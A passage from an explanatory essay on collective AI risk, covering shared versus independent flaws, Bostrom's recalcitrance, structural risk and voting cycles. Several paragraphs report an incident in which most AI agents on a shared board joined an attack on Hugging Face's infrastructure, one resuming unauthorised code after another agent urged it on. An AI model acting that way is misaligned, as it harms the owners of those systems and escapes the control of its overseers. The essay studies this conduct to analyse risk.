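| 100 | less than 1 in 10⁶⁴ | 1% |

Independent flaws are far worse than a shared flaw if one misaligned agent can cause a disaster, but only a shared flaw matters if it takes a hundred acting together. Even if only a tenth of each copy's risk came from a shared flaw, the chance of a hundred misaligned agents would be about 0.1%, and almost all of that would come from the shared flaw. If harm grew in proportion to the number of misaligned agents, the expected harm would be the same in both columns, and a regulator could ignore whether flaws were shared or independent.

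About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. This looks much more like a shared flaw than hundreds of separate ones, although a few agents refused on ethical grounds.

The agents were also in similar situations. Most had impossible tests, and all lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. When OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during these tests, it found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. A 1% chance of misalignment therefore depends on a model's circumstances, and a change in them can raise it for every copy at once.

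Agents can also spread misconduct among themselves. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could work. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It carried on after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Through persuasion like this, agents with independent flaws can end up misbehaving together. If ten misaligned agents each win over 0.9 others on average, and the recruits are equally persuasive, the group will grow to about a hundred.

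If all the copies react to a situation in the same way, testing a thousand of them in that situation reveals no more than testing one. The developer would learn more by trying a thousand different situations. The advantage of shared flaws is that the developer only has to fix each one once.

### Design effort and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same term for something else in *Superintelligence* (2014). For him, optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making an AI more intelligent. He set it against "recalcitrance", which describes how strongly the AI resists improvement:

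rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

If a team puts in 100 units of effort a year and the recalcitrance is 50, the AI gains 2 units of intelligence a year. The effort can come from the AI as well as from people. If the AI does all the work and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, then its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant. Under the same assumptions, its intelligence grows by the same amount every year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls.

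A team could put enormous effort into improving an AI and get nowhere. That would be a lot of optimisation power in Bostrom's sense, which measures the effort, but almost none in Yudkowsky's, which measures the result. You also can't tell from Bostrom's measure what the improved AI will do. A claim that "optimisation power is rising" could therefore mean either that AI is improving faster or that it is steering the world more strongly.

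Effort is easier to add up than bits, but duplicated work is also a problem for effort. If a thousand researchers all do the same experiment, you can count a thousand units of effort and a high recalcitrance, or one unit and a low recalcitrance, and get the same rate of improvement. To separate effort from recalcitrance, you need to know how much each extra researcher contributes, which is what adding up the effort was supposed to measure.

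Yudkowsky described a pessimistic scenario for AI progress in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one copy would. This resembles the divided search, where a million agents examining different options gain 20 bits over one agent. A logarithmic gain can still be large, since 20 bits was enough to remove all of a quantilizer's protection against a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

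### Goals that nobody holds

A group of agents can also cause harm even when each one does what its owner wants. People call this *structural risk*, a danger that comes from how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts, rather than from accidents or misuse. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that giving everyone an AI that faithfully serves them would not automatically make society safer, and might speed up an unhealthy process. He has attributed the largest share of the existential risk he estimates to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

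In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch imagined companies handing over more and more of their management to AI because they would lose business otherwise. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and get very good at production. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland. Critch argues that it hardly matters which companies take part, because if one refuses, a competitor does the work. By the baseline test, each company adds almost nothing, like the two agents that could each have got the park, even though the companies together ruin the planet.

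*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, offers a reason why institutions might stop serving people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI can fill these roles, that pressure weakens, even if no AI tries to seize power. The economy might stay just as good at getting results, but those results would gradually reflect people's wishes less. A count of bits would not show this change. The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere, and on people failing to use their votes or their ownership of companies to stay in charge while they still can.

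Such systems can exert optimisation power towards a goal that none of their members has. Consider ten factories on a river. Each saves 5 by dumping its waste, and each load of waste costs every factory 1, so a factory gains 4 by dumping, whatever the others do. When all ten dump, each saves 5 and loses 10, so all of them are worse off than if nobody had dumped. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of dumping and not dumping, this one makes the river dirtiest. If the baseline treats the combinations as equally likely, the factories have exerted 10 bits of optimisation power towards a dirty river.

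But any system with a predictable result, like the bottle cap, will score well on a ranking that puts that result first. We can test whether the factories are aiming for a dirty river by interfering with them. A system with that goal would try to get round a fine for dumping. The factories would stop if the fine were more than 4, because each of them dumps only to save money. It would be more accurate to describe them as ten optimisers whose efforts combine badly. Critch's companies would carry on if you replaced any one of them, but they too might respond to a change in the rules.

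A company is a more convincing optimiser than a market, because it has managers who make plans and a stated aim of making a profit. Yudkowsky wrote of "agencies" rather than "agents" so as to include well-coordinated groups. But even a small group may have no consistent preference ordering. Imagine three councillors deciding what to do with the town's plot:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
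|---|---|---|---|
| A | park | school | clinic |
| B | school | clinic | park |
| C | clinic | park | school |

A majority prefers the park to the school, a majority prefers the school to the clinic, and a majority prefers the clinic to the park. If the council ends up with a park, nobody can say whether it got its first choice or its last, so its optimisation power can't be calculated. Economists have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining people's rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions.

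OpenAI's agents had no agreed way of combining their views either. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked for consent on the board. It dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. These decisions probably depended on which agents happened to be reading the board at the time. Inferring the group's preferences from its behaviour would therefore probably be misleading, because it would imply that the group preferred breaking into a company's servers to emailing a researcher.
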